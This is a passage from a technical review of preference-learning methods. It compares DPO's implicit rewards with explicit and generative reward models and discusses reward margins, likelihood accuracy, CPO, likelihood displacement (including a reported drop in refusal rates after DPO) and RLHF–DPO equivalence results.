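To test the prediction with all weights trainable, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, 80 for training and 40 for testing. They wrote four preferred responses that express agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four rejected ones that express disagreement, such as "My judgement: no". After training, they replaced these with paraphrases. The accuracies below are averages over four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and three runs of each:

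| Responses | Prompts | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training and test | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrased | Training | 1 | 0.022 |
| Paraphrased | Test | 1 | 0.019 |

The explicit reward succeeded because the hidden states already distinguished agreement from disagreement. Before training, the max-margin direction ranked every paraphrased pair correctly in the instruction-tuned models and about 97% in the base models.

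An accuracy of 0.02 is much worse than the 0.5 in the theorem. It means the implicit reward was almost always higher for the paraphrase that disagreed. The choice of words may explain this. Both paraphrases of agreement begin "My response would be", and two of the four rejected training responses also begin with "My". Training makes "My" less likely as a first word, which lowers the reward of the paraphrased agreement. The paraphrased disagreements begin "I lean toward", and no training response starts that way.

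If so, the test clearly demonstrates sensitivity to tokens, but the exact figure is weak evidence about paraphrases in general. With only two paraphrases on each side, different opening words might have produced a result near 0.5, or even one in the implicit reward's favour.

### Paraphrases, translations, mathematics and code

Razin and colleagues then trained both kinds of reward model on ordinary preference data, using six instruction-tuned Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback in one experiment and, in another, 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, which contains right and wrong solutions to math problems.

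The experiments covered two ways in which test data can differ from training data. In a *token-level shift*, the responses have similar meanings but different wording. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4.1 created this shift by paraphrasing the test responses or translating them into French or Spanish. In a *domain shift*, the subject changes. For the models trained on UltraFeedback, the new subjects were mathematics and code. For those trained on RewardMATH, they were chat and code, while RewardBench's mathematics questions counted as a token-level shift.

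| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Token-level shift | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Token-level shift | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Domain shift | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit reward did better under both token-level shifts, as the theory predicts. On UltraFeedback, it led by 10.8 points for paraphrases, 5.0 for Spanish and 2.9 for French. However, the change in wording did not create this lead. The explicit reward already led by 10.6 points on the original wording, and it lost an average of 8.7 points when the wording changed, compared with 4.4 for the implicit reward.

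Razin and colleagues attribute explicit reward models' lead on the original wording to the same cause. A held-out response may resemble the training responses in meaning, but it rarely uses the same words, so even an ordinary test set involves a mild token-level shift. Lin and colleagues found no consistent lead on familiar data, which may be because their larger training sets, with between 22,000 and 340,000 pairs, left fewer unfamiliar wordings.

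The contrast is sharper in mathematics. After training on RewardMATH, the implicit reward was almost perfect on held-out pairs from that dataset but no better than chance on RewardBench's mathematics questions. The explicit reward got nearly all of the RewardBench questions right, though its success may partly reflect style. People wrote the right answers to these questions and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a reward model could score well by telling the two kinds of writing apart without checking the mathematics.

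Under domain shift, the implicit reward matched or beat the explicit one. The 10-point lead after training on UltraFeedback came mostly from RewardBench's mathematics questions, where the implicit reward scored 73.7% and the explicit one 51.3%. The implicit reward also did better on code, 83.0% to 75.4%, and both scored about 59% on RewardMATH. After training on RewardMATH, both were near or below chance on chat, but the implicit reward again did better on code, 74.0% to 60.4%.

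The theory explains why explicit rewards should have no special advantage in a new domain, but not why implicit rewards should do better, and Razin and colleagues leave that question open. One possible reason is that the code questions pair a correct program with a buggy one, so which is better can depend on a few tokens. An implicit reward, which adds up a term for every token, might reflect such a difference more easily than an explicit reward, which is computed from a single hidden state at the end. This could also explain why DPO models do well on the subtle differences in *RM-Bench*, but neither study tested it.

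The implicit reward's advantage under domain shift also doesn't appear everywhere. Lin and colleagues tested their Gemma-2B reward models on the reasoning part of RewardBench, which covers both mathematics and code. After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward scored 83.0% and the implicit one 71.7%. Razin and colleagues found the reverse with the same training dataset and a related benchmark. The explicit reward also scored higher after training on the Anthropic dialogues, by 70.3% to 65.0%, but the implicit one scored higher after training on Arena, by 73.6% to 62.0%. The studies used different models, settings and amounts of data, and it isn't clear which of these differences matters.

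### Ruling out other differences

Besides their sensitivity to tokens, implicit rewards differ from explicit ones in two ways. They use the hidden states at every position in the response, including early ones that reflect only part of its meaning, and they subtract the reference model's log-probability. Razin and colleagues tested both differences with Llama 3.1 8B by training an explicit model on the average of the hidden states across the response and an implicit model without a reference model. The explicit versions still did better with new wording, and the implicit versions still did as well or better in new domains.

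A third kind of reward model, the generative reward model, helps locate the cause. It takes the prompt and the response, followed by a question such as whether the answer is correct, and its score is the probability of the token "Yes". Like an implicit reward, this score comes from the unembedding matrix and the softmax. But the scored token is always "Yes", so the wording of the response affects the score mainly through the hidden state.

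Generative reward models behaved like explicit ones. After training on UltraFeedback, they reached 71.4% on the same dataset, 66.6% under token-level shift and 61.6% under domain shift. After training on RewardMATH, they scored 91.8% on RewardBench's mathematics questions, where the implicit reward had scored 51.5%. The problem therefore seems to come from using the probabilities of the response's own tokens, rather than from using token probabilities in general.

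### Why the size of reward differences matters

Ranking accuracy doesn't measure the size of reward differences, which reinforcement learning depends on. PPO reinforces responses that score higher than expected, so if all the samples have nearly the same score, the policy barely changes.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), an earlier paper by Razin et al., proves a version of this. If a reward model's scores have low variance across the starting policy's responses, the training objective is nearly flat, and both the learned reward and the true reward rise slowly. The variance is half the average squared difference between the scores of two sampled responses. The absolute difference between the two scores, $|r(x,y)-r(x,y')|$, is the *reward margin*.

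Suppose a policy produces four responses equally often, with true rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. One reward model scores them 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Another scores them 0, 1, 3 and 2. The first model ranks all six pairs correctly and the second only five, but the second model's scores have 10,000 times the variance. With the same learning rate and KL penalty, the policy will initially improve much faster with the less accurate model.

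In this example, multiplying the first model's scores by 100 would solve the problem. Razin and colleagues therefore divide each margin by the standard deviation of all the scores on the test set. The result reflects how much of the spread in scores comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts don't help because they don't affect the best policy.

By this measure, the explicit reward had the wider average margin under all six conditions in the table of accuracies, by 11% to 61%. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, for example, the margin was 1.01 for the explicit reward and 0.81 for the implicit reward. This suggests that explicit rewards would also be easier to optimize, but the test pairs weren't samples from a policy in training. According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, the same reward model can produce high variance for one policy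 and low variance for another.

A wide margin helps only if the ranking is right. After training on RewardMATH, the explicit reward's margin in other domains was 25% wider than the implicit reward's, but both were only about 50% accurate. Reinforcement learning with such a reward could change the policy quickly without improving it.

The margin matters when developers use an implicit reward to train another policy by reinforcement learning, as in PRIME. In Lin and colleagues' experiments with iterative DPO, the reward model only picked the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, so the explicit reward's advantage must have come from better rankings, not from the margin.

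Researchers also disagree about how well benchmark accuracy predicts training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. But *RewardBench 2* reports that its scores correlate strongly with results from both best-of-N sampling and PPO. The choice of test questions may therefore matter as much as the measure used.

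### Larger models and more data

The controlled comparisons only cover models with up to 8 billion parameters. Lambert and colleagues tested larger DPO models on RewardBench, where the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 scored 76.1% and the 13-billion-parameter version scored 73.4%. The larger implicit reward was somewhat better, but the top 20 contains no explicit reward model trained from the same starting point, so we can't tell from these scores whether the gap between implicit and explicit rewards had narrowed.

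Theory doesn't settle the matter either. The coefficient $\rho$ has the same form in a network of any size, which suggests that larger models would share the weakness. But the formula leaves out changes to the hidden states, and these changes might let a larger model treat synonyms alike.

The effect of the amount of data is just as uncertain. Razin and colleagues trained on at most 2,000 pairs, far fewer than developers normally use, and their clearest evidence for both the weakness on paraphrases and the strength on code comes from these small sets. Repeating both tests with all of UltraFeedback would show whether more examples of varied wording remove the weakness and whether the advantage on code remains.

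## When the implicit reward and the policy's own preferences disagree

A DPO policy may be more likely to write the worse of two responses even when its implicit reward ranks them correctly. The implicit reward measures how much training has changed a response's probability from the reference model's, so a response that was very rare at the start can become many times more likely and still be rare.

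The formula for the optimal policy shows when this happens. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ to the same prompt, $Z$ cancels and

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi^*(y_l)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} + \frac{r^*(y_w)-r^*(y_l)}{\beta}.$$

The term on the left is the policy's log-odds for the pair, and the first term on the right is the reference model's. Ideal training adds the reward difference divided by $\beta$. If the reference model's log-odds are negative enough, the sum is still negative.

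Suppose the reference model gives the better answer a probability of 0.01 and the worse one 0.30. The better answer's reward is one point higher, and all other responses have the same reward as the worse one.

| Policy | Better answer | Worse answer | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Optimal policy, $\beta=0.5$ | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| Optimal policy, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

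The reference model's log-odds for the better answer over the worse one are −3.40. With $\beta=0.5$, training adds 2, which leaves the worse answer about four times as likely as the better one. With $\beta=0.1$, it adds 10, which makes the better answer more than 700 times as likely as the worse one. The better answer becomes the more likely one when $\beta$ falls below about 0.29. Both policies have exactly the right implicit reward, which is one point higher for the better answer and implies that people choose it 73% of the time.

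The policy for $\beta=0.5$ isn't a mistake when judged by true value. It scores 0.031, compared with 0.010 for the reference model and −0.006 for the best policy that makes the two answers equally likely. That last policy scores lower because its extra KL penalty outweighs its extra reward. A developer who wants the better answer to be the more likely one has to lower $\beta$ or start from a different reference model.

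A low DPO loss therefore guarantees only the relative ranking of responses. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that the implicit reward's ranking accuracy is within $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ of the best attainable, where $\epsilon$ is the loss in excess of its minimum. They also note that a policy can do well on this measure while both the preferred and rejected responses become less probable.

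### How often policies find the better response more likely

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured the absolute ranking by counting how often a policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. They call this ranking accuracy, but the name *likelihood accuracy* distinguishes it from the accuracy of rewards.

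They tested two models trained with DPO and two trained with RLHF on a validation set with four human votes per pair. They also calculated the accuracy of the optimal policy from the formula above, using the votes to estimate the reward difference. The ideal figures below are medians over five values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10:

| Model | Whole response | Ideal | Corrected for length | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
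| Zephyr 7B (DPO) | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tülu 2 7B (DPO) | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B (RLHF) | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat (RLHF) | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

Accuracies below 50% are partly due to length. Every additional token lowers a response's probability, and people often prefer the longer of two responses. Correcting for length replaces the product of the token probabilities with their geometric mean, but models don't sample from that quantity, so Chen and colleagues doubt that it means much in practice.

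DPO barely changed these figures. On the same pairs, whole-response accuracy went from 41.5% before DPO to 42.1% after it for Zephyr, and from 41.9% to 42.1% for Tülu 2.

The ideal figures are probably too high. When all four raters agreed, the calculation assumed that only about one person in 1,000 would disagree, which adds 69 to the log-odds at $\beta=0.1$. But if 84% of people preferred a response, four raters would still all choose it about half the time, and an 84% preference adds only 17.

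Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on the Anthropic dialogues. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mostly because the implicit reward differences grew on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

They explain that the reference model determines how low the loss on a pair must fall before the policy's ranking of that pair changes. If the reference model's log-odds are $-c$, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once the loss is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. The loss starts at 0.69 for every pair. In the example with $\beta=0.5$, the loss would have to fall to 0.17, but at the optimal policy it is 0.31 when the label favours the better answer. For two long responses with log-odds of −50, the threshold is 0.007 even at $\beta=0.1$.

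This explains why DPO rarely reverses a ranking, but it doesn't show that RLHF would do better. Chen and colleagues derive the same optimum for both methods, and they didn't train a matched policy with PPO. The two RLHF models in the table scored no higher than the DPO models.

A higher likelihood accuracy doesn't always mean a better policy either. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, likelihood accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but later the win rate fell while accuracy kept rising. One possible reason is that likelihood accuracy only compares how likely the policy is to write each of two fixed responses, and it may almost never write either of them.

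### Later measurements

Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) calculated log-odds on UltraFeedback's training pairs for three versions of Llama 3 8B. Even the best version, which had already been trained on preferences with SimPO, a method that uses no reference model, assigned the rejected response a higher likelihood in about 45% of pairs. They also cite a 2024 result by Meng et al. that after DPO, the implicit reward and the policy's likelihoods rank a pair the same way only about half the time.

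Yuan and colleagues call the resulting problem premature satisfaction. Suppose $\beta=1$, the reference model's log-odds are −3, and training has raised the policy's to −1. The policy still assigns a higher probability to the rejected response, but the implicit reward is already 2 higher for the preferred one, so the pair's weight in the DPO gradient has fallen to 0.12.

Whether this is premature depends on how strongly people prefer the response. With a lead of two points, the predicted share of people who choose it is 88%. If that is the true rate, the upward push on the log-odds from 88% of the labels exactly cancels the downward push from the other 12%, and the policy has reached the optimum it shares with RLHF. If the true rate is higher, the policy has not yet reached that optimum, and the small weight slows it down.

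Researchers have drawn opposite lessons from these results. *FocalPO* (2025) concentrates training on pairs the model already ranks correctly, because DPO seldom corrects the others. Yuan and colleagues' method, HyPO, instead strengthens training on pairs the reference model gets wrong, by replacing the reference model's log-odds with zero whenever they are negative. In the example with $\beta=0.5$, this would make the better answer about seven times as likely as the worse one instead of a quarter as likely. Yuan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on instruction-following benchmarks.

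### A proposed condition for the equivalence

Yang and colleagues make a stronger claim. They argue that DPO and RLHF optimize the same objective if and only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives the preferred response the higher probability in every training pair. In terms of the reference model, the condition is

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} > -\frac{r^*(y_w)-r^*(y_l)}{\beta}.$$

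The example meets this condition at $\beta=0.1$ but not at $\beta=0.5$. Yang and colleagues say that when a pair violates the condition, RLHF still makes the best trade-off between reward and KL penalty, while DPO optimizes only the advantage over the reference model. They warn that DPO can then produce a policy that improves on the reference model but still gives the rejected response a higher probability, and that the loss does not show this.

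They found violations in 45.5% of pairs with Llama 3 8B Instruct at $\beta=0.1$. The reference model's log-odds had a standard deviation of 46.7, while the reward term added only 0.20 on average. That implies an average reward difference of 0.02, at which people would choose the preferred response just 50.5% of the time, so the reward scores are probably not on the scale the Bradley–Terry model requires. But a more realistic scale would not remove most of the violations. If the reward difference were one point for every pair and the log-odds were roughly normally distributed, about 37% of pairs would still violate the condition.

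### Why the condition is unnecessary

DPO can be derived without the condition, because substituting log-ratios for rewards is valid whether the optimal policy's log-odds are positive or negative. Yang and colleagues concede this in an appendix, saying the condition is needed for the two objectives to be equivalent, not for the substitution. In another appendix, they acknowledge that RLHF's optimal policy also favours the rejected response when a pair violates the condition.

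The claim therefore depends on the proof that the two optima differ. The proof takes the RLHF-optimal policy, slightly raises its log-odds on a pair that violates the condition, and shows that the DPO loss falls. But it counts only the label that favours the preferred response. Under the Bradley–Terry model with a finite reward difference, some people choose the other response, and raising the log-odds increases the loss on their labels.

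The example with $\beta=0.5$ shows the effect. Suppose the implicit reward difference rises from its correct value of 1 to 1.5:

| Labels counted | Loss at 1 | Loss at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only those for the better answer | 0.313 | 0.201 |
| 73% for the better answer, 27% for the worse | 0.582 | 0.605 |

With both kinds of label, the loss is lowest at the correct reward difference. This agrees with a standard result that Wills and colleagues apply to DPO. An unrestricted predictor has the lowest loss when its predicted reward difference equals the log-odds of people's choices. Those log-odds are infinite only if everyone makes the same choice.

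The proof also doesn't depend on the pair violating the condition. The same steps would show that the optima differ on pairs that satisfy it, which contradicts the other half of the theorem. That half shows that the optima agree when the labels follow Bradley–Terry proportions, and its argument works for any reference model that gives every response nonzero probability. Treating the labels as certain wouldn't fix the theorem, because the true reward difference would then be infinite and every pair would satisfy the condition.

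Real datasets usually contain only one label per pair, so a flexible enough network could fit each label as if it were certain and increase the implicit reward difference without limit. An explicit reward model trained on the same labels could do the same with its own reward difference, because the problem comes from having too few labels. It arises whether or not the reference model ranks the pair correctly.

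The "if and only if" in the theorem is therefore wrong, and Shi and colleagues' conditions for equivalence need no such addition. The observation behind the theorem is correct, since DPO can reduce its loss and learn the right reward differences while the policy still favours many rejected responses. But this follows from the KL penalty and the choice of reference model, which DPO shares with RLHF, not from using one network as both policy and reward model.

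### Constrained Preference Optimization

Yang and colleagues' remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), changes the objective itself. It adds a term to the RLHF objective that rewards the policy for higher log-odds on the training pairs. After an approximation, this becomes a DPO loss with a margin that the implicit reward difference has to exceed:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\hat r_\theta(y_w)-\hat r_\theta(y_l)-\gamma\Big[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\Big]\Big).$$

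The coefficient $\gamma$ sets the strength of the new term, and $\gamma=0$ gives ordinary DPO. Yang and colleagues prove that with a large enough $\gamma$, the optimal policy favours the preferred response in every training pair.

In the example with $\beta=0.5$, the better answer becomes more likely than the worse one under the policy once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.007. At that point, the implicit reward difference is 1.7 instead of 1, which predicts that 85% of people choose the better answer instead of 73%. CPO thus corrects the absolute ranking by inflating the reward difference, and its policy is no longer optimal for the original objective.

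For whole responses, the margin in this formula would be huge. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. At $\gamma=0.25$, the value used in the main experiments, the margin would be above $10^{29}$, and every pair would keep its full weight throughout training. The experiments presumably use rescaled probabilities, such as averages per token. If so, the formula's guarantee doesn't automatically apply to them.

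Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts and tested it on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. The results are win rates, with a correction for length on AlpacaEval 2:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| DPO | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| SimPO | 25.9% | 30.0% |
| CPO | 26.6% | 32.6% |

CPO's lead over DPO is small on AlpacaEval 2 and clearer on Arena-Hard, where CPO's 90% confidence interval overlaps with SimPO's but not with DPO's.

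Yang and colleagues also compared CPO with a version of DPO that clips negative reference log-odds to zero, the same change that HyPO makes. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 34.0% for CPO and 23.9% for the clipped version. They don't report a result for ordinary DPO with the same judge and reference model, so the comparison can't be used to check Yuan and colleagues' finding that clipping helped.

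CPO's largest gains came with deliberately damaged reference models. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the rejected responses from part of the dataset, then used the rest for DPO or CPO. GPT-4.1 again judged the results on AlpacaEval 2:

| Share of data used to damage the reference model | Pairs violating the condition | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
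| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

This is good evidence that CPO works better than DPO when the reference model is poor. It doesn't show that DPO has departed from RLHF, because RLHF's KL penalty would also keep its policy close to the same damaged model. Training with PPO from these reference models, with the same $\beta$ and a reward model fitted to the same pairs, would show whether RLHF recovers any better than DPO.

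## What fitting the reward does to responses outside the data

An explicit reward model can change its scores without changing what the language model writes. If further training lowers its scores for two answers by three points each, the policy's probabilities stay as they were until someone runs the second stage. With an implicit reward, the scores and the behaviour change together. If the implicit rewards of both answers fall, both answers have become less likely, and some other response has become more likely because probabilities add up to 1. For any prompt,

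$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r_\theta(y)/\beta} = 1,$$

so one implicit reward can fall only if another rises.

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards in each observed pair. It doesn't determine the total probability of the two responses or how the remaining probability is divided among other responses. Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, A, B, C and D, with true rewards of 1, 0, 1 and −2, so C is as good as A and D is harmful. The comparisons cover only A and B, and $\beta$ is 1.

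| Policy | A (in data) | B (in data) | C | D | Implicit reward of A minus B | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Optimal policy | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Probability moved to C | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Probability moved to D | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 1 | −1.30 |

The last three policies have the same DPO loss, and no policy has a lower loss with unlimited comparisons of A and B. The third has a higher expected reward than the optimal policy only because the expected reward column leaves out the KL penalty. In the last two, the preferred response has lost half its probability.

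An explicit reward model fitted to these comparisons has no direct evidence about C and D either. If it scored D at 3 and the other responses correctly, the policy that exactly optimizes the second stage would produce D 71% of the time. But lowering its scores for A and B doesn't force its score for C or D up.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) use linear algebra to explain why infinitely many policies can share the minimum loss. Each comparison in a dataset constrains one reward difference, and there are far more possible responses than comparisons. Their example uses two contradictory labels for one pair, but the loss would leave the policy underdetermined even without contradictions, because adding the same amount to the log-ratios of both responses in a pair never changes the difference between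 them.

### Labels treated as certain

As the previous section noted, a dataset with one label per pair also lets the reward difference grow without limit. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, write out the loss for a single comparison in which the reference model gives both responses the same probability. If $a$ is the policy's probability for the preferred response and $b$ its probability for the rejected one, the loss is

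$$\log\big(1+(b/a)^\beta\big).$$

The loss approaches zero as $b$ does, even if $a$ is only 0.1. A larger $\beta$ makes the loss fall sooner, but it still keeps falling as $b/a$ shrinks. At $\beta=0.1$, a loss of 0.01 requires $b/a$ to be about $10^{-20}$.

Azar et al. (2023) objected, in Rafailov and colleagues' summary, that DPO's loss keeps falling as the implicit reward difference between the two responses grows, and so doesn't effectively enforce the KL constraint. Azar et al. proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a quadratic one, $(x-1)^2$, where $x$ is that difference. This loss is lowest at $x=1$ and rises as the difference grows beyond that. Fisch et al. (2024) proposed distilling an explicit reward model into the policy. They also studied the case in which the probabilities of both responses approach zero.

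A fixed margin bounds the reward difference but doesn't determine how much probability each response gets. The last three policies in the table all have an implicit reward difference of 1, so IPO's loss is zero for each of them, including the one that produces the harmful response 75% of the time.

### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define *likelihood displacement* as a fall in the average log-probability of preferred responses while the training loss improves. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

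Earlier explanations blamed limited model capacity, long responses or interactions between many training examples. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers and then ran DPO. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs:

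| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

When the two answers had opposite meanings, as in the third row, most of the notable gains in probability went to other spellings of the preferred answer. When the two answers had similar meanings, probability often went to an answer that meant the opposite.

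The cause lies in the hidden state after the prompt, which the analysis of a single gradient step in the section on unseen responses held fixed. Training on a pair moves this hidden state in the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$, the difference between the two tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix. Every token whose row points in that direction gains, whether or not it appeared in the data. For a minimal example, let each row be a single number that measures how affirmative a token is. "No" over "Never" then gives a difference of $-1-(-2)=1$, and a step that raises the hidden state by 1 has this effect:

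| Token | Row | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | −1 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Never (rejected) | −2 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Yes | 1 | 0.20 | 0.69 |

The step made "No" more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but did so by making negative answers in general less likely. Rows in real models have thousands of entries, so two similar tokens can also differ in ways that have little to do with meaning. Razin and colleagues prove that for one-token answers, the preferred answer's probability falls faster the larger the inner product of the two answers' rows, and the more strongly the rows of other likely tokens align with the difference between those two rows.

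For longer responses, the hidden states along the way matter too. Write $H_w$ and $H_l$ for the sums of the hidden states just before each token of the preferred and rejected response. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

$$\langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2,$$

and a higher score predicts more displacement. The formula simplifies the theorem by setting coefficients that are usually positive to 1, but it worked well in tests. Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The higher the group's score, the more the preferred responses lost, and in the lowest-scoring groups they gained. Neither the number of edits separating two responses nor the similarity of their final hidden states predicted the outcome.

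### Losing refusals by training on refusals

The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. They ranked refusals above answers that complied and used a reward model to break ties. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals.

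DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct, with similar drops on test prompts. Training only on pairs of two refusals also lowered the rates, as did training only on pairs of two compliant answers. Training on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised them.

These results show that DPO can spread a preference between two refusals to requests that the model was being trained solely to refuse. They don't measure how much worse DPO is than RLHF, because the study has no PPO run on the same pairs. An explicit reward model trained mostly on comparisons between refusals might also misjudge compliance. But PPO would have sampled compliant answers and made them more or less likely according to their scores.

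Later work has found displacement in other settings. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that one training step on an isolated pair raises the probability of the preferred response and of others with similar meaning, and barely affects unrelated ones. With many pairs, this spillover could cause training on one comparison to lower the probability of a response preferred in another. In models that process both images and text, *ACPO* (2026) found that the implicit reward of preferred responses rose at first under DPO and fell markedly after step 1,000. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still treated displacement as a problem direct methods have to solve.

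### When a fall in probability is harmless

Rafailov and colleagues argue that some fall is to be expected. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before they start DPO. If the preferred responses then resemble samples from the reference model, their average log-ratio is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

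which is never positive and becomes more negative as the policy moves away. In their experiments, win rates first rose as this average fell, and dropped only after it had fallen further.

Song and colleagues object that both responses in a pair usually come from the reference model, so the preferred responses are better than its average sample. The formula then applies to preferred and rejected responses taken together, and the preferred ones can still gain probability, as A does under the optimal policy in the first table.

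One proposed explanation for why training lowers the log-probability of preferred responses is that the best response may be missing from the data. A simulation of this case used 100 responses with 16 features each, a reward that was a weighted sum of the features, and 10,000 comparisons drawn from the first 50 responses, which did not include the best one. Both DPO and a reinforcement learning method with an explicit reward model lowered the average log-probability of the preferred responses and raised that of the best one. Both methods could use the features to infer the value of a response outside the data.

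This shows that displacement is a poor warning sign by itself and isn't unique to implicit rewards. Its effect depends on whether the network's generalization moves probability to better responses, as in this simulation, or to worse ones, as in the refusal experiment.

### Xu and colleagues' theorem

Xu and colleagues prove that every policy RLHF can return, if both of its stages find an exact optimum, also minimizes the DPO loss, but that some minimizers of the DPO loss are policies RLHF could never return. Their counterexample has three responses and one comparison, in which the first response beats the second:

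| | First response | Second response | Third response (not in data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A DPO solution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| RLHF | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both trained policies bring the DPO loss to its minimum of zero. RLHF can't produce the third response because its optimal policy multiplies that response's reference probability, which is zero, by a finite number.

The separation depends on the reference model giving the third response a probability of exactly zero, but a language model's softmax gives every token some probability. If the reference model gave the third response a probability of one in a billion, an explicit reward model could fit the comparison and still score that response high enough for the RLHF policy to produce it 90% of the time. The two sets of possible solutions would then coincide, as in the equivalence results for networks that can represent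 every reward. Song and colleagues add that the counterexample treats the label as certain and allows arbitrarily large errors in the reward.

In practice, the explicit reward's scores are finite, and PPO applies its KL penalty to samples from the policy. Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks, eight prompts and eight responses. Both the DPO policy and the explicit reward model overvalued some responses that the data didn't cover. DPO raised the probability of such responses, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept them unlikely. The test is tiny, but it suggests that PPO's advantage comes from the second stage, when it trains the policy, since the reward model made a similar mistake to DPO's. PPO also did better than DPO in their experiments with language models.

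### How coverage limits the damage

Song and colleagues assume only the small average error that supervised learning can guarantee, not that labels are certain. Their example again has two covered responses and a third to which the reference model gives no probability. Suppose DPO's implicit reward for each covered response is 0.1 too low. At $\beta=1$, each then has 90% of its optimal probability, and the other 10% goes to the third response. At $\beta=0.1$, the same error moves 63% of the probability to the third response. The KL divergence from the reference model is infinite in both cases, so the policy's true value is minus infinity.

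The general bounds quantify the coverage conditions described in the first section. If the average squared error of the reward is $\varepsilon$, the loss of true value is at most of order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $C$ is the coverage constant. For RLHF with scores between $-R$ and $R$, a policy counts as near the reference model if its KL divergence from that model is at most $2R/\beta$.

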